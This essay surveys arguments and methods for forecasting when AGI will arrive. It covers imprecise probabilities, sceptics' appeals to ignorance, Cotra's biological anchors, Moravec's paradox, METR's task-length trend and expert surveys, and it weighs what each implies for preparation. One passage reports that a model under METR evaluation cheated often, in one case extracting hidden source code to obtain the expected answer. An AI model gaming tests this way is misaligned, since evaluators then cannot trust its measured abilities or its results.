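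The philosopher Adam Elga described another drawback of imprecise probabilities in 2010. Suppose someone thinks the chance of AGI by 2040 is between 10% and 80%, and hears of two bets. The first loses $10 if AGI arrives by 2040 and wins $15 if it doesn't, while the second wins $15 if it arrives and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so many versions of imprecise probability theory allow the person to turn down both. A person with a single probability would always accept at least one, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. Defenders of imprecise probability can reply that someone who knows both bets are coming should consider them together.

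A wider range also makes it harder to learn from experience. Suppose a funder does not rule out any upper limit y above z. The next doubling is certain to succeed if y is only twice z and has almost no chance if y is enormous, so the funder's range runs from nearly 0 to 100%. If the doubling fails, the funder can rule out the lowest limits, but the remaining ones give the same range for the following doubling, and this stays true however many doublings fail.

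## What ignorance about hardness implies about the date of AGI

In ordinary debates about AGI, people rarely choose a probability distribution. They go straight from saying that nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are to a conclusion about dates. Sceptics conclude that predicted dates are worthless, because they depend on how hard those problems are. Many go further and say that AGI is far off, or that people can at least ignore it for now.

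### What else the claim would prove

People can sometimes tell how hard a problem is before anyone has solved it. Suppose a teacher makes up a quadratic equation for homework and picks large coefficients by rolling dice, so that quite possibly nobody has ever solved it. The teacher still knows that the equation is easier than P versus NP, and could say roughly how many minutes the class will need.

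People who make the claim will reply that they meant problems that need a new idea. This restriction is sensible, but they then have to show that AGI needs new ideas and that nobody has useful evidence about how hard those ideas are to find. Such evidence exists for some problems that need new ideas. For example, before anybody had solved either version of the Navier–Stokes problem, mathematicians knew that the unforced version was at least as hard as the forced one.

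A forecaster who doesn't know how hard the remaining problems are can still assign a probability to each possible date for AGI, using a range of possible difficulties and a guess at how fast effort will grow. The forecast may be poor, but it can still be better than assuming that AGI has no chance of arriving soon.

The worst mistake is the last step, because "AGI is far off" is itself a claim about dates. If nobody can have grounds for thinking that AGI will arrive before 2035, then by the same reasoning nobody can have grounds for thinking that it will arrive later. Sceptics who conclude only that forecasts of early AGI have no basis avoid this mistake, as long as they also give up any confidence that AGI won't come early.

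### Lists of unsolved problems

The sceptical argument is much stronger when sceptics name the unsolved problems. The six in the Effective Altruism Forum post include continual learning and data efficiency. Models mostly stop learning when their training ends, while people keep learning all their lives. People can also pick up a skill from a few examples, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, studied 971,000 human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the highest rank.

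If larger models won't overcome such weaknesses, somebody has to discover something new about how learning works, and nobody has a good record of predicting when discoveries like that will happen. AGI would need all of these discoveries, so it couldn't arrive before the last of them.

This argument relies on evidence about what current systems can't do, which anyone can check again next year, so it is no longer an argument from ignorance. Such evidence can give a good lower bound on the date of AGI without giving an upper bound, which is how the same post can call AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and also call it impossible to choose between 30 years and 120. Someone who visits a building site and finds only a hole in the ground can be sure that nobody will move in next week, without knowing whether the house will take one year or five.

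But a lower bound needs its own evidence, and these lists provide less of it than they seem to. The claim that larger models will never learn efficiently is itself a judgment about how hard an unsolved problem is for one particular method. And if progress in basic science is unpredictable, it may also be faster than expected.

Some people who argue this way put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, though they may add that such numbers, including their own, mean very little. A figure that low is hard to justify. If they allow a 2% chance that their list is mistaken, and a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within seven years in that case, the overall chance is at least 0.2%, which is twice the limit they set.

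Lists of missing abilities can also go out of date quickly. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation, but AI systems now do both.

However, Yudkowsky also gave a reason not to conclude too much from such successes. People don't know how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed progress in AI, but it also showed that chess was easier than people had thought. The tasks that machines still can't do may remain unsolved because they are harder.

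### Possible soon and likely soon

Yudkowsky uses the same ignorance to argue that nobody can rule out early AGI, and that people should therefore prepare for it now.

The conclusion that nobody can rule out early AGI needs very little support, but it is also weak, since it holds whether the chance is 1% or 90%. One reader of the essay described having once spread 95% of their probability evenly over the next century and left 5% for later, which gives AGI a 9.5% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Someone with this view can't rule out AGI within a decade but thinks it very probably won't happen.

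Yudkowsky claims that experts can learn almost nothing about when a technology will arrive from their sense of how far away it is. He thinks that when researchers say a technology is fifty years away, they often mean only that they don't see how to build it, and that they feel the same way whether it is really fifty years away or two.

He adds that tools improve quickly. In 2017 he estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. Researchers who judge the difficulty of AGI by how laborious their work is today are therefore estimating how hard it would be to build with today's tools, not with the better tools its builders will have.

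His historical evidence is weaker. Besides Wilbur Wright's fifty years, he cites Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and produced one three years later. Aird (2020) points out in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that giving an event a 10% chance isn't a mistake just because the event happens. We would need many of Fermi's forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out, to tell whether he was a bad forecaster. People who look for experts' blunders could probably find four good examples whether experts were wrong 1% or 99% of the time. A reader replied that Fermi had first said "remote possibility", and that a forecast that misleads its listeners is not much better than a wrong one.

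Yudkowsky also argues that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, but most forecasters have only average knowledge. When Fermi's reactor was already running in Chicago, physicists outside the project may still have thought nuclear power was fifty years away. Aird objected that wartime physics was far more secret than AI research. That objection has weakened since 2020, because AI companies have produced several of their most striking results with unreleased models.

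At a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of at least 80% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best recent score had been between 50% and 60%, and a paper with a score of up to 70% appeared within about six weeks.

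Yudkowsky took the silence to show that the researchers had no real model of future progress. But they could have had good reasons to think that AGI was more than two years away without knowing exactly what the next two years would bring, just as I can be sure that a friend can't lift a car without knowing the heaviest weight they can lift. The silence is a stronger reason to doubt confident claims about the coming decades, since people who struggle to say what will be impossible in two years are unlikely to know what will be impossible in thirty.

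Another reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20, even just before the roll that succeeds. With one roll a year, the chance of success is always 5% within the next year and about 40% within the next ten.

Nothing indicates in advance how the die will land, so the example supports Yudkowsky's claim that AGI may arrive without a clear signal. But someone who knows the die's odds can still give the right probability for every date, so a lack of warning signs doesn't show that forecasts are worthless.

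### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

One form of the sceptical argument is that a situation is completely uncertain, that nobody can predict anything about it, and that it will therefore be fine. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He writes that people argued this way about the date of AGI for years, and that AI then moved faster than most people expected.

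"MR" is Marginal Revolution, a blog where the economist Tyler Cowen had just published an essay about AI, which also appeared in The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). The essay is about what AI will do to the world, not when AGI will arrive. Cowen argued that nobody foresaw where printing or fossil fuels would lead when people first used them, and that nobody can foresee where AI will lead either. He called for "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is fairly unlikely.

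Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of this argument, so he answered three possible readings of it. One is that hardly anything threatens to wipe out humanity, so people need strong evidence before they expect AI to do so. He replied by asking what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We would have no record of earlier visits from which to estimate the danger.

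Estimates of the risk that AI will kill everyone depend on which past events people compare it to, and they can choose whichever suit them. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times, a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

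Cowen might instead have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a chance of about 1%. But anyone could halve this estimate by thinking of another hundred harmless motives for the aliens, such as studying us or converting us to their religion, without changing anything about the ship. Similarly, someone who lists a hundred years in which AGI might arrive can't conclude that next year has a 1% chance without a reason to think that all the years are equally likely.

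The last reading is that people should assume a danger doesn't exist until somebody proves it does. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, although nobody had yet done a study that could have found any.

These are good replies, but they leave out part of Cowen's case. Alexander doesn't quote Cowen's support for work on AI alignment, some of which Cowen has funded. He also doesn't quote Cowen's answer to people who ask whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing. Cowen replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks that an unusually stable period of history is ending with or without AI, so people will face radical uncertainty anyway, and that AI at least offers large benefits in return.

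This depends on several predictions, including that AI will bring immense benefits and that countries won't agree to slow it down, but not on the idea that unpredictable things are safe. *Thinking about Life with AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, points out that it is already a bold prediction to say AI's effects will be as unpredictable as those of fire or the printing press.

### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

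Alexander also proposes that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different figure needs a reason other than uncertainty.

Suppose someone who claims to know nothing about AGI applies this rule to dates. They give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2100. Together, these figures imply that AGI has no chance of arriving between 2031 and 2100, which someone with no information has no basis for believing. If they apply the rule to decades instead, AGI has a 50% chance of first arriving in each of the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s, which adds up to an impossible 150%.

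The rule fails because nobody is totally uncertain about these statements. Anyone who understands them knows that AGI can first arrive only once, and that it is at least as likely to arrive by 2040 as by 2030. A person could stay consistent by using 50% for a single date and fitting the other probabilities around it, but total uncertainty doesn't help them choose that date.

The rule works better as a requirement that people give reasons for their estimates. Whether someone gives AGI a 2% or a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, they can't defend the figure just by saying that the future is uncertain.

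### Narrow dates and scheduled ideas

Ignorance about difficulty is a strong reason to doubt narrow ranges of dates for AGI. If the total effort spent on a problem doubles every year, it grows fourfold in two years, so someone who says that AGI will arrive in a particular two-year period is claiming to know the effort it needs to within a factor of four. People have rarely estimated effort that accurately for problems that needed a new idea. Under the log-uniform prior with a million-fold range, the middle 80% of the probability covers 16 years if total effort doubles every year, and about 280 years if it grows by 4% a year.

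In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends giving wide ranges. His own 80% range for AI that could take over the world runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord warns that if a forecaster sums up such a range as "four years", almost everyone will take it to mean three to five. If that time passes and no such AI has arrived, they may dismiss the whole forecast, including the part about later years.

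The same ignorance is a good objection to plans that depend on finding a missing idea by a certain date. A company can schedule the construction of a data centre because builders have put up many before. If continual learning needs a new idea, the company can pay people to look for it but can't schedule the discovery. It would be gambling if it borrowed billions and needed the idea within two years to repay them.

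Governments would be taking a similar gamble if they assumed that researchers will find a reliable way to control AGI before anyone builds it. So would people who put off all preparation because AGI still needs one more idea, since somebody may already have had that idea.

### Burden of proof

In a trial, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In debates about AGI, people tend to place this burden on their opponents. In a podcast episode he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argues that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. Ord places the burden on developers, arguing in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that ordinary standards of evidence should apply to anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers.

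Both are proposals about what people should do while the evidence is inconclusive, not estimates of how likely anything is. Jurors who think a defendant is probably guilty may still have to acquit, and they can do so without changing their minds about what happened.

A low starting probability is the closest thing to a burden of proof for beliefs. Karnofsky's 2021 post *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of founders who say their startup will be the next Google. There are perhaps millions of startups, and almost none become anything like Google, so the founders need very strong evidence.

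Davidson's starting estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or odds of 8 to 92. To raise that to 50%, a person would need evidence about 12 times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would need evidence 999 times as likely to reach 50%.

Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2036 at more than 10%, defining it as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He concluded from Davidson's figure that the burden of proof wasn't enormous. He also considered a much less favourable starting point for his broader claim that this may be the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a randomly chosen century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky argues that this century is plainly not typical, since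 the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. The burden of proof therefore depends mainly on which comparison people start from, and they have to argue for that choice too.

### Decisions without a date

When Fermi explained that by a "remote possibility" he meant 10%, the physicist Isidor Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means that we may die of it, according to Aird, who takes the story from a book by Ord. Rabi was disputing what people should do about a 10% chance, not Fermi's estimate.

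Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparing for AGI. If AGI arrives within five years, the preparations will prevent $20 billion of damage. If it arrives later, the money is wasted, because there would have been time to prepare anyway. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 5%, so an official who thinks the chance is 10% and another who thinks it is 60% should both support it.

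If the only effective measure costs $8 billion, it is worthwhile only if the chance of early AGI is above 40%, so the two officials should disagree about it. Cheap precautions can be justified even if early AGI is unlikely, but expensive ones are justified only if it is fairly likely. Even a cheap precaution needs more justification than the fact that nobody can rule out early AGI. If the chance is 0.1%, the government should spend no more than $20 million to prevent the same damage.

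Early and late arrival of AGI also call for different preparations. Ord compares a government to a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town can't build earthworks to divert the lava within a year, so it needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early. But if it only plans an evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. The mayor shouldn't just pick the expert whose date is most convenient.

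Waiting until the experts agree would make sense if they were likely to agree in time. Ord thinks this is very unlikely for AGI, and that by the time they did agree, only hasty and blunt measures would be left. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If people knew that aliens would land in thirty years, they would start thinking about it today. Anyone who prefers to wait should be able to say what they will do later and when they will start.

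A wide range of possible dates is also a reason not to give up on slow projects, such as writing a book, training researchers or founding a new field. Ord puts the chance of AI that could take over the world arriving within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the best quick project, it is still about eight times as good in expectation.

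This calculation assumes the quick project will be useless later, or at least no more useful than it is now. A reader replying to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI is less useful if AGI comes early. If so, people who are unsure about the date should give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone suggests.

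Ord agrees that governments should do much more to prepare for AGI arriving early, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting later dates. He doesn't think each person has to prepare for every date. One person can take a rare chance to do something useful this year while another spends ten years building an institution, as long as people don't all prepare for the same date.

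Some people may hesitate to act for reasons that have little to do with the date. Yudkowsky suggests a test for anyone who thinks a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on. The test is to imagine that everyone else also believes the chance is 50% and considers it right to act on that belief. If acting then feels much easier, they were probably more worried about looking foolish than about getting the date wrong.

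## Forecasts that try to measure how hard AGI is

An official deciding whether to spend $8 billion on preparing for AGI needs to know whether the chance of early arrival is above 40%. Forecasters estimate that chance in several ways. Some estimate how much computation AGI needs and work out when companies will have that much. Others extend a trend, list what AI still can't do, or ask experts. The assumptions about difficulty in these other forecasts can be hard to find.

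### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to put a number on the difficulty of AGI. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" predicted when somebody would build transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains this as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that would probably have to be about as smart as a human. In outline, Cotra estimated:

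1. how much computation the human brain does per second;
2. how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much;
3. how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement;
4. when companies will be able to afford it, given how fast spending grows and prices fall.

The training requirement was the hardest part to estimate. A network that has to plan years ahead gets feedback less often than one that plans seconds ahead, so it probably needs far more training. Cotra made several guesses and took a weighted average. The highest guess was all the computation that animal brains have done during evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts this at about 10^45 operations, nearly all of them in nematode worms. Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations.

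Cotra's central date was in the early 2050s. In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast and found that she had predicted spending and the price of computation quite well. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't test their improvements on it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching the 2012 program, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main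 part of the model.

Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If AGI needs 10^12 times as much effective computation as GPT-3 did, reaching that amount takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Davidson's 2023 version of the model had a median date of 2043, which moved to 2030 when John Crox put in the measured growth rates.

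A mistake about the difficulty of AGI would matter much less. If AGI needs a thousand times more computation than Cotra thought, growth at the faster rate makes up the difference in about three years. So this method needs only a very rough estimate of difficulty, provided that a lack of computation is what prevents AGI.

Nobody can check that condition yet. Alexander could compare Cotra's growth rates with what happened, but her date only with what other forecasters now expect. A corrected date of 2030 matches many of their forecasts, but all of them may be wrong.

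A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had helped shape Cotra's forecast, and that if she had assumed faster algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little choice because she had only one suitable study of algorithms to work from. The commenter pointed out that Cotra later moved her date to 2040 by changing about five other things, which suggests that the model could easily be adjusted.

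### The brain as proof of possibility

Human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible, and they give some indication of the resources it requires. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, used brains to make forecasts about tasks that AI can't do at all yet, which have no trend to extend.

Erdil, then at Epoch AI, estimates that a brain does about 10^15 operations per second. A person has lived about 10^9 seconds by age 30, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train an AI to do anything an adult can do. Leading models passed that amount around 2023. They are also trained on far more data than any person sees. On this account, they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

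Evolution found such an algorithm, and Erdil argues from the physics of energy use that it can't have used more than 10^45 operations. People had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations on AI by 2025. Lacking a better way to narrow the range, he applies a log-uniform prior, which treats each power of ten as equally likely. If the starting point is 10^30, 15 powers of ten remain, and he expects computation to grow by three powers of ten by 2030. That makes the chance of finding the algorithm by then 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then adds that the true figure should be higher, since companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

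I think 10^45 is a weaker upper bound than it looks. Repeating evolution on a computer would require a simulated world in which intelligence is an advantage, and nobody knows how detailed that world would have to be. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also argued in 2012 that any beings who ask how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, even if evolution fails to produce it on nearly every other planet. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that evolution would succeed again with the same amount of computation. Still, raising the upper bound from 10^45 to 10^60 would only lower Erdil's 20% to 10%.

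### Moravec's paradox

Erdil also uses evolution to predict which tasks AI will master first. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily play checkers like an adult, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The idea that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that we perceive and move well, without noticing the effort, because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and feels hard because we are bad at it.

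If this is right, AI should become capable of scientific reasoning earlier than most people expect. Erdil draws that conclusion and disagrees with a 2023 study that treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would be hard for language models to automate.

Nobody has properly tested the paradox, according to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, and AI researchers mostly discuss the interesting ones, such as football, which people can play and robots can't, and web search, which computers do far better than people do. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hopeless for both, such as picking next year's hit songs.

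Suppose that out of a hundred tasks, 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are hard only for machines and 10 are hard only for people. How hard a task is for people then correctly predicts how hard it is for machines in 80 cases. But someone who looks only at the other 20 will find that Moravec's paradox holds every time.

This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. It matters less for AGI, which only has to do what people can do, so tasks that are hopeless for everyone don't count. For the remaining tasks, difficulty for people could still be a poor guide to difficulty for machines.

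Another explanation for the pattern, proposed in the essay, is that AI does well where it gets quick, accurate feedback. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn who won each one, but no one can tell it which of a million legal arguments are good. The mathematical results of 2026 fit both explanations, since proof is a recent human skill and a computer can check it. Tasks that are evolutionarily recent but hard to check would help distinguish the two. The evaluation organisation METR tried one such task, scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people. This result favours feedback over evolution, though it is only one test.

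Either explanation can also falsely reassure people that a task that looks hard won't be solved soon. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until about 2012, when deep learning suddenly made it work. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, before Moravec published his book.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to finish it, without any comparison to the brain. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses these times to give each model a "50% time horizon", the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. For example, a model that completes nearly all five-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and hardly any day-long tasks has a horizon of two hours.

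In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every 196 days overall, and every 131 days since 2023. To get a date for AGI from this trend, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that would count as AGI. The table shows how long the trend would take to reach three candidate horizons, starting from 16 hours.

| Horizon that counts as AGI | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
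|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |

A career is 480 times as long as a month, but using a career instead of a month as the task length required for AGI delays the forecast date by only three to five years. As with biological anchors, the assumed difficulty has rather little effect on the date because growth is exponential, provided that the trend continues and human working time measures what AI still lacks.

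Measuring the trend has become harder. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so few tasks were left that the best models would fail. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested the same way. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

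In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential improvement continued on some tasks, but models remained weaker where success is hard to check. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the best models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

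Performance at work may be much further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. The extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Critics pointed out that impossible tasks would lower the horizon of even a perfect worker. But Epoch AI got a similar impression from its own tasks, with Hong (2026) reporting in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

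There may be no correct scale to settle the matter. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. The step from one hour to two may be much smaller than the step from one month to two, or it may be larger, and the graph looks the same either way.

METR also can't time people on a task that nobody has finished, so if AGI has to make discoveries that no human has made, the time horizon doesn't cover them.

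### Low scores and missing abilities

Forecasting a date from a list of missing abilities requires judging how hard each one is to obtain, and people often base that judgment on how badly AI does now. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of small game-like environments whose rules the player must discover, shows how misleading this can be. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize.

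A score near zero is very little help in estimating how far a model is from passing a test. If a high-jump bar is set at 1.5 metres, a toddler and someone who can jump 1.45 metres will both fail every time. The thirty-point gap between the set-ups shows that the same test can also be harder for the same model in one set-up than in another.

Earlier lists went wrong in a different way, by leaving out abilities that AI later developed. Erdil cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do. It omits programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

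### Self-driving cars

Progress can also reveal that a task is bigger than anyone thought. Steve Newman argues in *The AI Progress Paradox* (about 2023) that this makes forecasts of AGI too optimistic. People assumed that playing chess well or doing well in an advanced biology exam required real reasoning. When machines did both without general intelligence, people learned that general intelligence involved something more. On this view, the estimated distance to AGI barely shrinks as AI improves.

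Newman's main example is self-driving cars. Several did well in a race through a mock city in 2007, but 16 years later the technology still wasn't ready for general use. The cars had driven millions of miles without a driver and met problems that no engineer had listed. People disabled them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and one car drove into wet concrete.

Self-driving cars have since become a paid service in several American cities, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes them as already much safer than human drivers. The problem was therefore solvable, although it took far longer than most companies had promised. Much of the delay probably came from the need for high reliability. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on the road, so a car that makes a serious mistake every ten thousand miles is impressive but not safe enough to run without a driver.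 A forecast of when cars would complete half their trips without help would have given a much earlier date than a forecast of when they would no longer need a driver. Similarly, AGI may take longer than METR's 50% horizons suggest, because employers need tasks done more reliably than half the time.

A forecaster can allow for hidden obstacles, like the programmer who expects another bug after every fix. Newman concludes that estimates based on current abilities are always likely to be too optimistic. Cotra's forecast, however, was too pessimistic, partly because she allowed for difficulties in transferring progress from image recognition to transformative AI.

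### The record of AGI predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 onwards. A little over a third put it 16 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. Only 12 of the 55 predictions by people whose lifespan was known fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives little support to the joke that AI researchers expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

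The finding that made the paper famous, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column supposed to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. When AI Impacts sorted people by occupation, 54% of predictions from researchers working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, so the difference doesn't show which group knew more.

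The clustering mostly remained, but it doesn't prove bad reasoning. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.5% chance of arriving each year will give a median of about 20 years whenever they are asked, as in the example of the 20-sided die. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 are also not a fair test of all 95, because only predictions with early dates could have failed by then.

Larger surveys have since shown that expert opinion is unstable. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate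 of how hard either would be.

Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" with strong records on other subjects how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said about 9% and the superforecasters about 2%. AI won gold in July 2025. One surprise could be bad luck, but across four tests of AI the experts gave the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less.

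### Forecasts in late 2026

Google DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known forecasters who expect AGI soon, define it differently. Legg predicts "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. Digg reported that in November 2026 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and *The Free Press Journal* reported in October that he expected it within two to three years. He has proposed testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Hardly anyone could do that, so an AI could meet Legg's definition and still fall far short of passing Hassabis's test.

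Cotra's expectations have changed the most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

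Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, disagrees. He wrote the older forum post that gives AGI a 3–10% chance within about 10 to 15 years. One of his reasons is that language models learn from text in which people have already done the thinking, so a model's good answers are weak evidence that it could have done that thinking itself. The proofs of 2026 weaken this argument, because nobody had written them before. But if those proofs mostly combined existing techniques in new ways, AI may still lack whatever people use to invent techniques.

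### If AGI needs one more idea

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from insight. They thought people could predict grind fairly well, but that anyone who forecasts AGI by treating it as grind must first show that it needs no new insight. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though they took the problem's age as a hint that a solution probably wasn't close.

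If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, extrapolations of task length would fail, possibly without warning, since models could go on completing longer and longer tasks of the kind METR sets. Forecasts based on the brain's computing power, such as Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, would also fail, because companies could have all the computation they need and not know what to do with it. Hassabis's two to three years would probably be too short. Erdil's 10–20% would stand because he already assumes that the right algorithm is missing, and so would Davidson's priors, because they don't depend on current methods.

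New ideas can also bring the date forward. Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's report, arguing that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Alexander thinks no revolution in methods has happened so far. But he notes that progress on METR's tasks sped up around 2024, when companies learned to improve answers by letting models compute for longer, and Cotra's model had not allowed for that.

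Legg's 65% may already include some chance that an idea is missing. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2028 if existing methods are enough, and a 10% chance if somebody still has to find an idea. Someone who sees a 31% chance that an idea is missing would then arrive at Legg's figure. Someone who sees a 70% chance would arrive at 34%, even if they agree with Legg about everything else.
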